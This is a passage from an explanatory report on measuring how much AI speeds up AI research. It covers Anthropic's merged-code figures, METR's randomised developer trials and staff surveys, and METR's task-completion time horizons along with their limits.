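All of these results assume that a line written in 2026 is equivalent to a line of the same kind written in 2024. If AI uses more lines for the same job, M is too high. The best evidence Kwa found comes from a METR trial in early 2025 that randomized whether open-source programmers could use AI on each task. The ten programmers who completed both kinds of task added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57).

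Dividing eight by 1.83 to discount for wordiness leaves a rise of about 4.4 and a Cobb-Douglas uplift of about 2.1. In the version with routine and high-stakes code, the range falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. This discount alone brings the estimate down to around two. However, the trial is a weak basis for any particular discount because it was small and used models that are now far out of date.

Kwa replies that the timing limits how much of the rise wordiness can explain. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code by the end of 2025, and output per person more than tripled over the next two quarters. The newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of that later rise must have another cause. This argument is reasonable for wordiness that comes from a model's style, but Kwa concedes that wordiness may also grow with speed, since people who no longer have time to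 read their code can't trim it. A company could measure the effect by sampling code from 2024 and 2026 and having an AI system shorten each sample as far as possible without changing what it does.

The later rise could also consist of code that works well but hardly matters. Kwa's colleagues at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a web page for monitoring long-running agents. The economist Tom Cunningham calls such work "Cadillac tasks". Some of the additional work is not trivial. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But nobody would have done that work by hand, so the fixes were worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

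The CES model already allows for some of this, because each additional line is worth less than the one before it. Kwa also gives a lower bound on the value of marginal code. AI speeds up most people's work on such code by less than 25 times. If they still choose it over writing important code by hand, marginal code that would have taken an hour without AI must be worth at least 1/25 (4%) of an hour of important work. This bound is very low, and it holds only if people choose sensibly.

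Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the analysis, agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but objected to drawing so much from a single metric. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times than to eight. Taking the square root of 2.5 gives an uplift of about 1.6. Kwa lists both discounts as plausible but thinks they are unlikely to push the uplift below two, especially since AI must also help with work other than code. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as fast, the original estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. After all the adjustments, Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5.

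The disagreement is about whether at least half of the new lines add nothing. If half do, the eightfold rise becomes fourfold and the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls to two. Anthropic has published nothing about its code that settles this.

### Who writes the code, and why

The formula for M assumes that researchers divide their time so as to produce the most research. They may instead write code because it has become more fun or because their employer wants them to. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's staff have a reason to use Claude as much as possible, since they are testing their own product and learning what it can do.

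The case against strict complements also depends on this assumption. Kwa observes an eightfold rise, assumes that researchers spend their time well, and concludes that extra code must be a fairly good substitute for other work. Someone confident that code is useless without new ideas could conclude from the same rise that researchers are producing too much code. Time records would show whether people now spend more or less of their day on code, but not whether they are right to do so.

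Changes in who contributes code can move the average in either direction. If Claude allows salespeople to merge an occasional small change, each of them counts as a contributor for the next twelve months and lowers the average. But if half of the contributors write nearly all the code and the other half stop coding and drop out of the count, the average nearly doubles without anyone writing more. Kwa considers such a drop in contributors unlikely, and it would be odd for fewer people to write code just as it became easier.

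Rush was more worried about whose work the figure covers. Anthropic's codebase includes code for its products as well as its research. If AI has sped up product engineers much more than researchers, the company-wide average overstates the uplift in research, as Kwa acknowledges. Anthropic could answer this objection by publishing a separate figure for its research teams.

### Quality and survival

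Studies outside Anthropic give some idea of what happens to code when AI starts to write it, though they concern older tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), by Hao He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compared several hundred open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that had not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have. This increase disappeared after two months, but automatic checkers kept finding about 30% more potential problems in the adopters' code, and its complexity stayed about 40% higher. A count of added lines would therefore have shown a huge productivity gain in the first month and almost none in the third.

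Anthropic's output doesn't fit that pattern, because it kept rising for over a year. Anthropic's engineers use much better models, and they could not have sustained such growth if tangled code had slowed them the way it apparently slowed the Cursor projects. Many of them thought Claude's code was somewhat worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Researchers can judge code quality without asking the programmers by measuring how long the code lasts. The analytics company GitClear examined 211 million changed lines from 2020 to 2024 and reported in 2025 that the share of new code revised within two weeks had risen from 5.5% to 7.9%. It also found more duplicated code. Both trends fit the spread of AI tools, but GitClear could not tell which lines AI had written, and programming habits changed in other ways over those years.

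*Will It Survive?* (2026) did separate the two. It followed more than 200,000 pieces of code in 201 open-source projects and found that code written by agents lasted longer than code written by people. At any given time, a line from an agent was about 16% less likely to be changed. This counts against the idea that AI produces disposable code. It is less clear evidence that the code is valuable, because code also goes unchanged when nobody uses it or when nobody understands it well enough to change it. A diagram that a researcher looked at once could survive in a codebase for years. Survival would be a better weight for merged code if researchers combined it with a record of use, such as how often other parts of the system run the code.

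Merged code has passed a quality test, since someone has to approve each change, but Anthropic changed that test while output was rising. Human review had become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they can merge. The company calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website, so the new process may well be stricter about bugs. The calculation doesn't show whether the process is equally strict about code that works but isn't needed.

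### From uplift to the speed of research

Research speeds up by less than researchers do, because experiments also need compute. With Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute, Kwa's conversion is

speed of research = (uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, 2.83^0.55 is about 1.77. An uplift of 2.5 gives 1.66, and Rush's figures give about 1.3.

When Anthropic described its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it said AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Kwa sees no contradiction, because an uplift above two can coexist with a research speed below two. Still, 1.77 is close to a doubling, and the lower estimates fit Anthropic's description better.

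The formula also shows that a company's research could speed up a great deal without AI doubling its speed. Kwa puts compute growth at threefold a year, which by itself raises research input by a factor of about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold over two years while uplift reached 3.52, research would be 5.1 times as fast, but AI's contribution would only just have reached a factor of two.

### Forty-five times as much code

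The eightfold figure is already out of date. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), an AI-generated item on a Chinese financial news site, reports that, according to the filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, and engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

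If Anthropic counted in the same way as before, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, after rising by about 40% in the previous one. Putting 45 into Kwa's model removes the convenient cancellation, because 45 is a long way from 7.4:

| σ | Uplift if code rises 8-fold | Uplift if code rises 45-fold | Coding speed-up needed for 45-fold | Speed of research at 45-fold, with compute unchanged |
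|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 550 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 6.7 | 45 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 12.2 | 23 | 4.0 |

The estimate now depends on σ. Kwa earlier rejected low values of σ because a coding speed-up of 23 times was too large to believe. Applying the same reasoning now would require a σ of at least two, an uplift of at least twelve, and researchers spending 96% of their time on code. A σ of 0.5 gives a more modest uplift, but only if AI has made coding 550 times as fast and researchers spend about 4% of their time on it. It is easier to believe that most of the lines added since the spring contributed little to research.

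## METR's developer trials and researchers' own estimates of speed-up

Estimating uplift from merged code requires a production function and a guess about what the extra code is worth. A randomised trial avoids both by letting people use AI on some tasks, forbidding it on others, and comparing how long the tasks take. METR has run two such trials with software developers. The first gave a clear result, but for AI tools that are now obsolete. In the second, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR did not trust its own figures. Asking people how much AI helps them is easier, but their answers depend heavily on the question.

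### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

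The trial estimated

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative value means that AI saved time. Because the developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, wordier code could not inflate the result as it inflates a count of lines.

| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
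| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The developers were slower with AI but believed they had been faster. Average completion times differed by 34% before adjustment, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own predictions. The 19% slowdown is adjusted for this difference.

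The evidence for the slowdown is not very strong, because the interval nearly reaches zero. The evidence that the developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger, since even the bottom of the interval is far from the −20% they believed. METR considered making this error the headline because it seemed more likely than the slowdown to hold in other settings. The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times.

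Screen recordings suggest that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects so well that AI could add little. Becker and colleagues warned that newcomers to a project might gain a lot from the same tools, and that better models might speed up even these developers.

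### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained why they considered the trial's data unreliable. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. These estimates correspond to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, and both intervals include zero change.

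The main problem was that developers had come to dislike working without AI. More of them declined to take part because the trial would forbid AI on half of their tasks. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

The problem of propensity also arises in this experiment. The estimate depended on which tasks developers chose to submit, and random assignment makes the comparison fair only for those tasks.

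An invented example shows how this can distort the result and even hide progress entirely. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes two hours by hand. AI saves 4% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three, and the developer withholds those three. The trial finds a saving of 4%, but the true saving across all ten is 30%. If a better model saves 90% on five of the tasks instead of three, and the developer withholds all five, the true saving rises to 47%, but the trial still finds 4%.

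Other problems affected the tasks that were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. People who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed to the refusals, although from its interviews the main cause seemed to be that developers expected more from AI.

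The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, made a rough allowance for the missing tasks, which can't be recovered from the data. TFD estimated a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample, 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. Assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that they resembled the high end of those observed, TFD estimated a speed-up of about 20%. The true figure could be higher, because AI may have sped up the withheld tasks far more than any that developers submitted. For example, a task that takes 2 hours with AI instead of 20 would be well outside the range in TFD's data.

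METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much faster. The refusals are also some evidence, since people seldom turn down paid work on tasks they chose in order to keep a tool they consider useless. But they are evidence of what developers believe, and the first trial showed that such beliefs can be badly wrong.

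### Two trials from late 2026

Researchers can avoid these refusals by giving everyone AI and varying the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

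Participants in this pilot did not have to work without AI, and they could not withhold tasks from the study. However, the 1.8 figure is a speed-up relative to Opus 4.6, so it excludes any speed-up that Opus 4.6 already provided. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, the total speed-up would be 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7, but the 1.5 would have to be estimated separately.

Speed-up also depends on the task. AI has become exceptionally good at making training code faster, where success is easy to score. On a similar test that Anthropic gives each new model working alone, Claude Opus 4 sped up the starting code about threefold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Newer models probably bring smaller gains in parts of research where success is harder to score.

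Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a larger trial that kept a control group with no special access. Anthropic picked 400 social scientists at random to receive Claude Code free for two months, and surveyed both groups over six months. Those with free access began 14% more empirical projects, but they did not submit or post more papers. The extra projects may still lead to papers, since six months is a short time to produce one, or they may have been barely worth starting.

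This trial also had a selection problem, because Anthropic recruited only people who had not yet adopted coding agents. Regular use among the quantitative social scientists it surveyed rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026, and those who expected to gain most had presumably adopted early. The control group also used AI. For example, 25% used it to clean data, compared with 34% of the group with free access. The 14% is therefore the effect of easier access on late adopters, and the effect of AI on heavy users could be quite different.

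### What staff report

Surveys can estimate speed-up without requiring anyone to work without AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview. On the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI. Anthropic considered a large gain plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR had shown that developers overestimate such gains.

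In an earlier, smaller survey about Opus 4.6, the 16 respondents gave answers from 1.3-fold to eightfold, with a median of twofold. The two surveys had different groups of respondents and perhaps different questions, so the doubling of the median is weak evidence that Mythos Preview doubled anyone's productivity.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that "productivity" could mean several things. A company might compare AI with making its existing staff work faster, with hiring more people, or with doing last week's tasks by hand. The post guessed that the first, uplift in the strict sense, was about 1.55. It also pointed out an inconsistency between the fourfold figure and Anthropic's statement that doubling its overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift were four, doubling progress would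 take an uplift of forty, whereas Redwood Research's model requires only about 5.3. Either Anthropic uses a very different model of research, or its fourfold figure does not measure uplift.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. To reduce the ambiguity, it asked separately how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and, in three ways, how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. On one of the value questions, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

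Even the value answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

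### The survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

A staff survey can also err in the other direction. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey could not support this conclusion.

The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same unanimous result as sixteen who thought it was zero.

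Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Contacting only the people who gave high answers can lower the final count but not raise it. METR saw only summaries of these conversations, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

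The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees read in the opening lines that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model belonged at a higher risk level, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR recommended using more neutral wording, surveying more people, and either adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but on the basis of its own tests and the model's months of public use rather than the survey.

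This survey's faults would tend to make AI look weaker and the productivity polls' faults would tend to do the opposite, so no single correction for bias in staff surveys would be right for both.

### Old tasks and new tasks

Even people who knew exactly how much time AI saved on every task could give very different answers about their overall speed-up. Suppose a researcher used to spend four hours a day coding and four on other work, and AI makes coding ten times faster and changes nothing else.

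The old day's work now takes 4/10 + 4 = 4.4 hours, so the speed-up on the old mix of tasks is 8/4.4, or about 1.8, which is the figure Amdahl's law gives. If the researcher still spends four hours on each kind of work, the four hours of coding produce what used to take 40. The new day's work would take 40 + 4 = 44 hours without AI, so the speed-up on the new mix is 44/8, or 5.5.

In a note on how people switch tasks, METR (2026) explains why the true gain in value lies between the two figures. With AI, the researcher could do 1.8 times as much of both kinds of work each day. They would choose a different mix only if it were worth at least as much, so the gain is at least 1.8. Without AI, the new day's work would take 44 hours, or 5.5 days. But someone with 44 hours and no AI would find a better use for the time than spending 40 of those hours on coding. So 5.5 days without AI are worth at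 least as much as one day with it, and the gain is at most 5.5.

Economists make this argument about the cost of living, where it dates to a 1924 paper by Alexander Konüs. A price index based on what people used to buy misses the benefit of switching to goods that have become cheaper. An index based on what they buy now overstates that benefit, because they would not have bought those goods at the old prices.

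Where the true gain falls within this range depends on how well code can replace other work. With the Cobb-Douglas function, the gain is the square root of ten, or about 3.2. The table shows how the range widens as AI improves.

| Coding speed-up | Old mix of tasks | Value (Cobb-Douglas) | New mix of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
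| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 50.5 |

A vague question about speed-up mattered little when AI doubled the speed of coding, but at a hundredfold speed-up, two honest people with identical experiences could give answers that differ by a factor of 25.

METR's survey respondents reported a median speed-up of 3. If they had their current work in mind, the corresponding gain in value in the table is 2.2, slightly above the 1.4 to 2 they reported for value. The choice of tasks could therefore explain most of the gap between their answers on speed and value.

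Anthropic's fourfold figure is harder to interpret. The question was about projects that people would have worked on regardless, which suggests that the figure applies to their old mix of work. But if coding used to take half of their time, even instant coding would only double their speed on that mix. A fourfold gain would require AI to have made everything else at least twice as fast too. If respondents answered for their current work instead, a sevenfold speed-up in coding would be enough, and the gain in value would be about 2.6. This is close to the 2.5 that Kwa derived from merged code, but it only weakly supports either figure, because both calculations assume that coding took half of the time.

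Estimates based on finished work always reflect the mix of tasks people do with AI, including some they would not have done without it. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff, using an AI model to estimate how long their work with Claude Code in January 2026 would have taken by hand. Dividing these estimates by the time they actually spent gave speed-up factors between 1.5 and 13, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as loose upper limits. In a sample of eight code changes by one employee, work that this person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time by hand. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in 2025, they put the share of such work at 27%.

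Epoch AI, a research group, applied the same method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, they produced code that would have taken an experienced engineer over 24 hours to write by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. An engineer without AI could not have written that much code in a day, but would not have tried to either.

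The two limits hold only if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose tasks accordingly. The developers in the first trial did not know this. Someone who wrongly believes AI saves time may switch to tasks on which it wastes time, and the true gain can then fall below the lower limit.

### Calibration and a trial inside an AI company

Researchers can use a trial to calibrate cheaper methods if its participants also answer survey questions. In early 2025 the developers believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's fourfold figure by 1.5 would give 2.7. This correction comes from only 16 developers, who used old tools, and in May 2026 METR knew of no other study that had measured both belief and performance in the same group. Researchers could calibrate estimates from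 transcripts in the same way. A company could then apply the corrected method to its records every month without repeating the trial, as long as it occasionally checked that the correction still held.

Companies also have records that follow the same people over time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Because the comparison follows individuals, the rise can't be explained by adopters having been more productive all along, but people may have adopted a tool just when they had work that suited it, or switched to tasks that produce more countable output. A trial inside the company could test both explanations.

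Such a trial would not need to be very large. The interval in METR's first trial corresponds to an error of about 17% in either direction. With the same precision, a measured uplift of 2 would place the true figure between about 1.7 and 2.3, which is enough to distinguish Redwood Research's guess of 1.55 from Anthropic's 4. The hard part is getting people to comply, which is easier for a company because it can decide who has access to which model.

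The company would have to assign whole teams to work with or without AI for a month or more, and agree on their goals beforehand, because employees who alternated weeks could save the suitable tasks for the weeks with AI. This would leave fewer units to compare, which would increase the error. Teams with AI should be free to run many agents at once, because a trial that hands out one task at a time misses that benefit. At METR, the employee with the largest time savings kept more than two agents running on average. The company should also count abandoned projects and judge the results by their value to the business. The judges could be managers or researchers who don't know which teams had AI.

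The greater the uplift from AI, the more output a company loses by taking AI away from a team to measure it. If the uplift is 2, the team loses half of its output, and if it is 4, three-quarters. This may be why even outsiders with unusual access have relied on other evidence. METR examined Anthropic in autumn 2026 and estimated from performance data, staff surveys and roughly 15 interviews that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A company would lose much less output if it gave some teams the newest model a month later than others. This would measure only the gain from one model to the next, as in METR's pilot, but the company could repeat it with every release and multiply the results.

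## METR's task-completion time horizons

Testing an AI system by itself doesn't require taking AI away from a working team, and outsiders can do it once they have access to the model. METR runs the best-known test of this kind, which estimates an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of task that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often researchers, businesspeople and journalists now cite it.

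The hours in a time horizon measure task difficulty, but people often misread them. METR (2026) points out that a horizon of 12 hours does not mean that an AI system can work alone for 12 hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

### From task results to a horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each must be a single piece of work, with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem.

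METR then pays professionals with about five years of experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. Leaving out failed attempts can make a hard task look shorter than it is, because the people who finished it may have been the quickest.

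Next, an AI agent attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between zero and one, to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this step as predicting success from the logarithm of human time, so that going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. The curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

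Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) rearranges this to give the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take an agent with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. For a success rate of 80%, 1/p − 1 is 0.25. Raising this to the power of 1/0.6 gives about 0.099, and 12 hours × 0.099 is 1 hour 11 minutes. The same calculation gives the other horizons:

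| Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

These values resemble those of a real model. Anthropic puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Chan and colleagues, writing at about the same time, put the 80% horizon of the most advanced model at 1 hour 10 minutes. Quoting only the first figure makes the model sound about ten times as capable as quoting only the second. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result.

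An agent's success rate can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some of its failures therefore come from differences between tasks of similar length, and running the agent again would not eliminate them.

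The curve in the example is so flat that a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the agent's success rate on 12-hour tasks rose from 50% to 60%, and β stayed the same, its horizon would rise from 12 hours to nearly 24.

### The trend since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised test with 228 tasks instead of 170 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of the new estimates in minutes.

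| Model | Released | Original tasks | Revised tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 (170 to 729) |

METR calculates the confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. The intervals can be very wide. The original estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 50 minutes (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026), with an interval from under 2 hours to 21 hours. This width mostly reflects uncertainty about how a model would do on different tasks. Because all the models attempt mostly the same tasks, a comparison between two models is more reliable than their overlapping intervals suggest.

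The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of growth. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the original test and 131 days on the revised one, because the revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the earlier ones. For models released since 2024, the doubling time on the revised test was 89 days.

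But growth seems to have sped up. The time horizon rose from two hours for o3 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in about ten months, a doubling every four months, and Anthropic cites the same pace. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a very wide confidence interval, and warned that its test was unreliable above 16 hours.

A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold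 increases. The leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the rapid growth in those years may be an artifact of the scale. This effect can't explain the growth since o3, whose horizon was already past that stretch.

Extrapolating the trend is even riskier. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tried four shapes of growth curve and found that all four fit the data equally well. The horizon would reach 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033 if growth stays exponential, but could do so as early as mid-2028 if growth keeps speeding up. The paper also found that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they do not account for how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

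### Why METR ran out of tasks

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon to estimate where its success rate crosses 50%. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the horizon lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on a few failures and on the slope of the curve at shorter lengths. The revised test had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a difference of ten percentage points in success on them is about three tasks. In the example above, that difference was enough to double the horizon.

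The revision increased the number of these long tasks from 14 to 31, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already described the new test as nearly saturated. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

Longer tasks are expensive to make because people have to do them first. Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours would use 3,600 hours of skilled work, or about two working years, even if nobody failed. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the lengths of the others. If those estimates were twice the true lengths, horizons in that range would be about twice as long as they should be. New tasks also soon become too short to measure further progress. If horizons double every four months, they will reach the limit of a test that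 covers four times the current horizon in eight months.

METR released its next set in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The set added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

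### The people in the comparison

METR's human testers, like the agent, are new to each task. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks they probably take longer than an expert who knew the project would. If such an expert worked three times as fast, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to four hours of the expert's time. This adjustment matters for researchers at AI companies, who know their own code well. It would not change the doubling time if familiarity sped up tasks of every length by the same factor, but familiarity may help more with long tasks, where there is more to learn first.

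The testers' motivation also matters, though it seems to affect the level of a horizon far more than its trend. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different definition, based on where an AI system's success rate falls below that of people. By this definition, Opus 4.5 had practically caught up with METR's testers, which explains the absurd figure. If people with better incentives did twice as well on the longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes, but the projected date at which AI matches people would move only from early to late 2026.

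### Clean tasks and automatic scores

Real research seldom comes with complete instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. METR also asked open-source maintainers to review agents' code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. METR's *Notes* report that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes, but add that agents might do better if they could respond to comments, as a human programmer would. Still, an agent that passes a 12-hour task may leave several hours of work for someone else.

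AI companies can also train their models on work similar to METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original test had only 14 tasks of between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models in 2025. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning problems. METR had published descriptions of the tasks, and OpenAI openly trained its programming models in these areas. The post does not accuse companies of trying to raise their METR scores, and they have commercial reasons to improve these skills. Either way, horizons may grow faster than ability at work that nobody trains for.

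METR's best reply is that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The similar trends support the claim that AI is improving quickly in general, but the variation means a 12-hour horizon for software does not carry over to other parts of research.

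For the November results, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is part of its own staff's job, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason for these weak results is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when a program can check the answer immediately, while it may take months to find out whether a research direction was the right choice.

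Anthropic has more encouraging evidence on judgement. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn during a project, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's better in 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when researchers had made mistakes, the result does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than a researcher. The improvement between the two models is more informative, though it concerns small decisions within projects that someone else had chosen.

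### Other benchmarks for AI research

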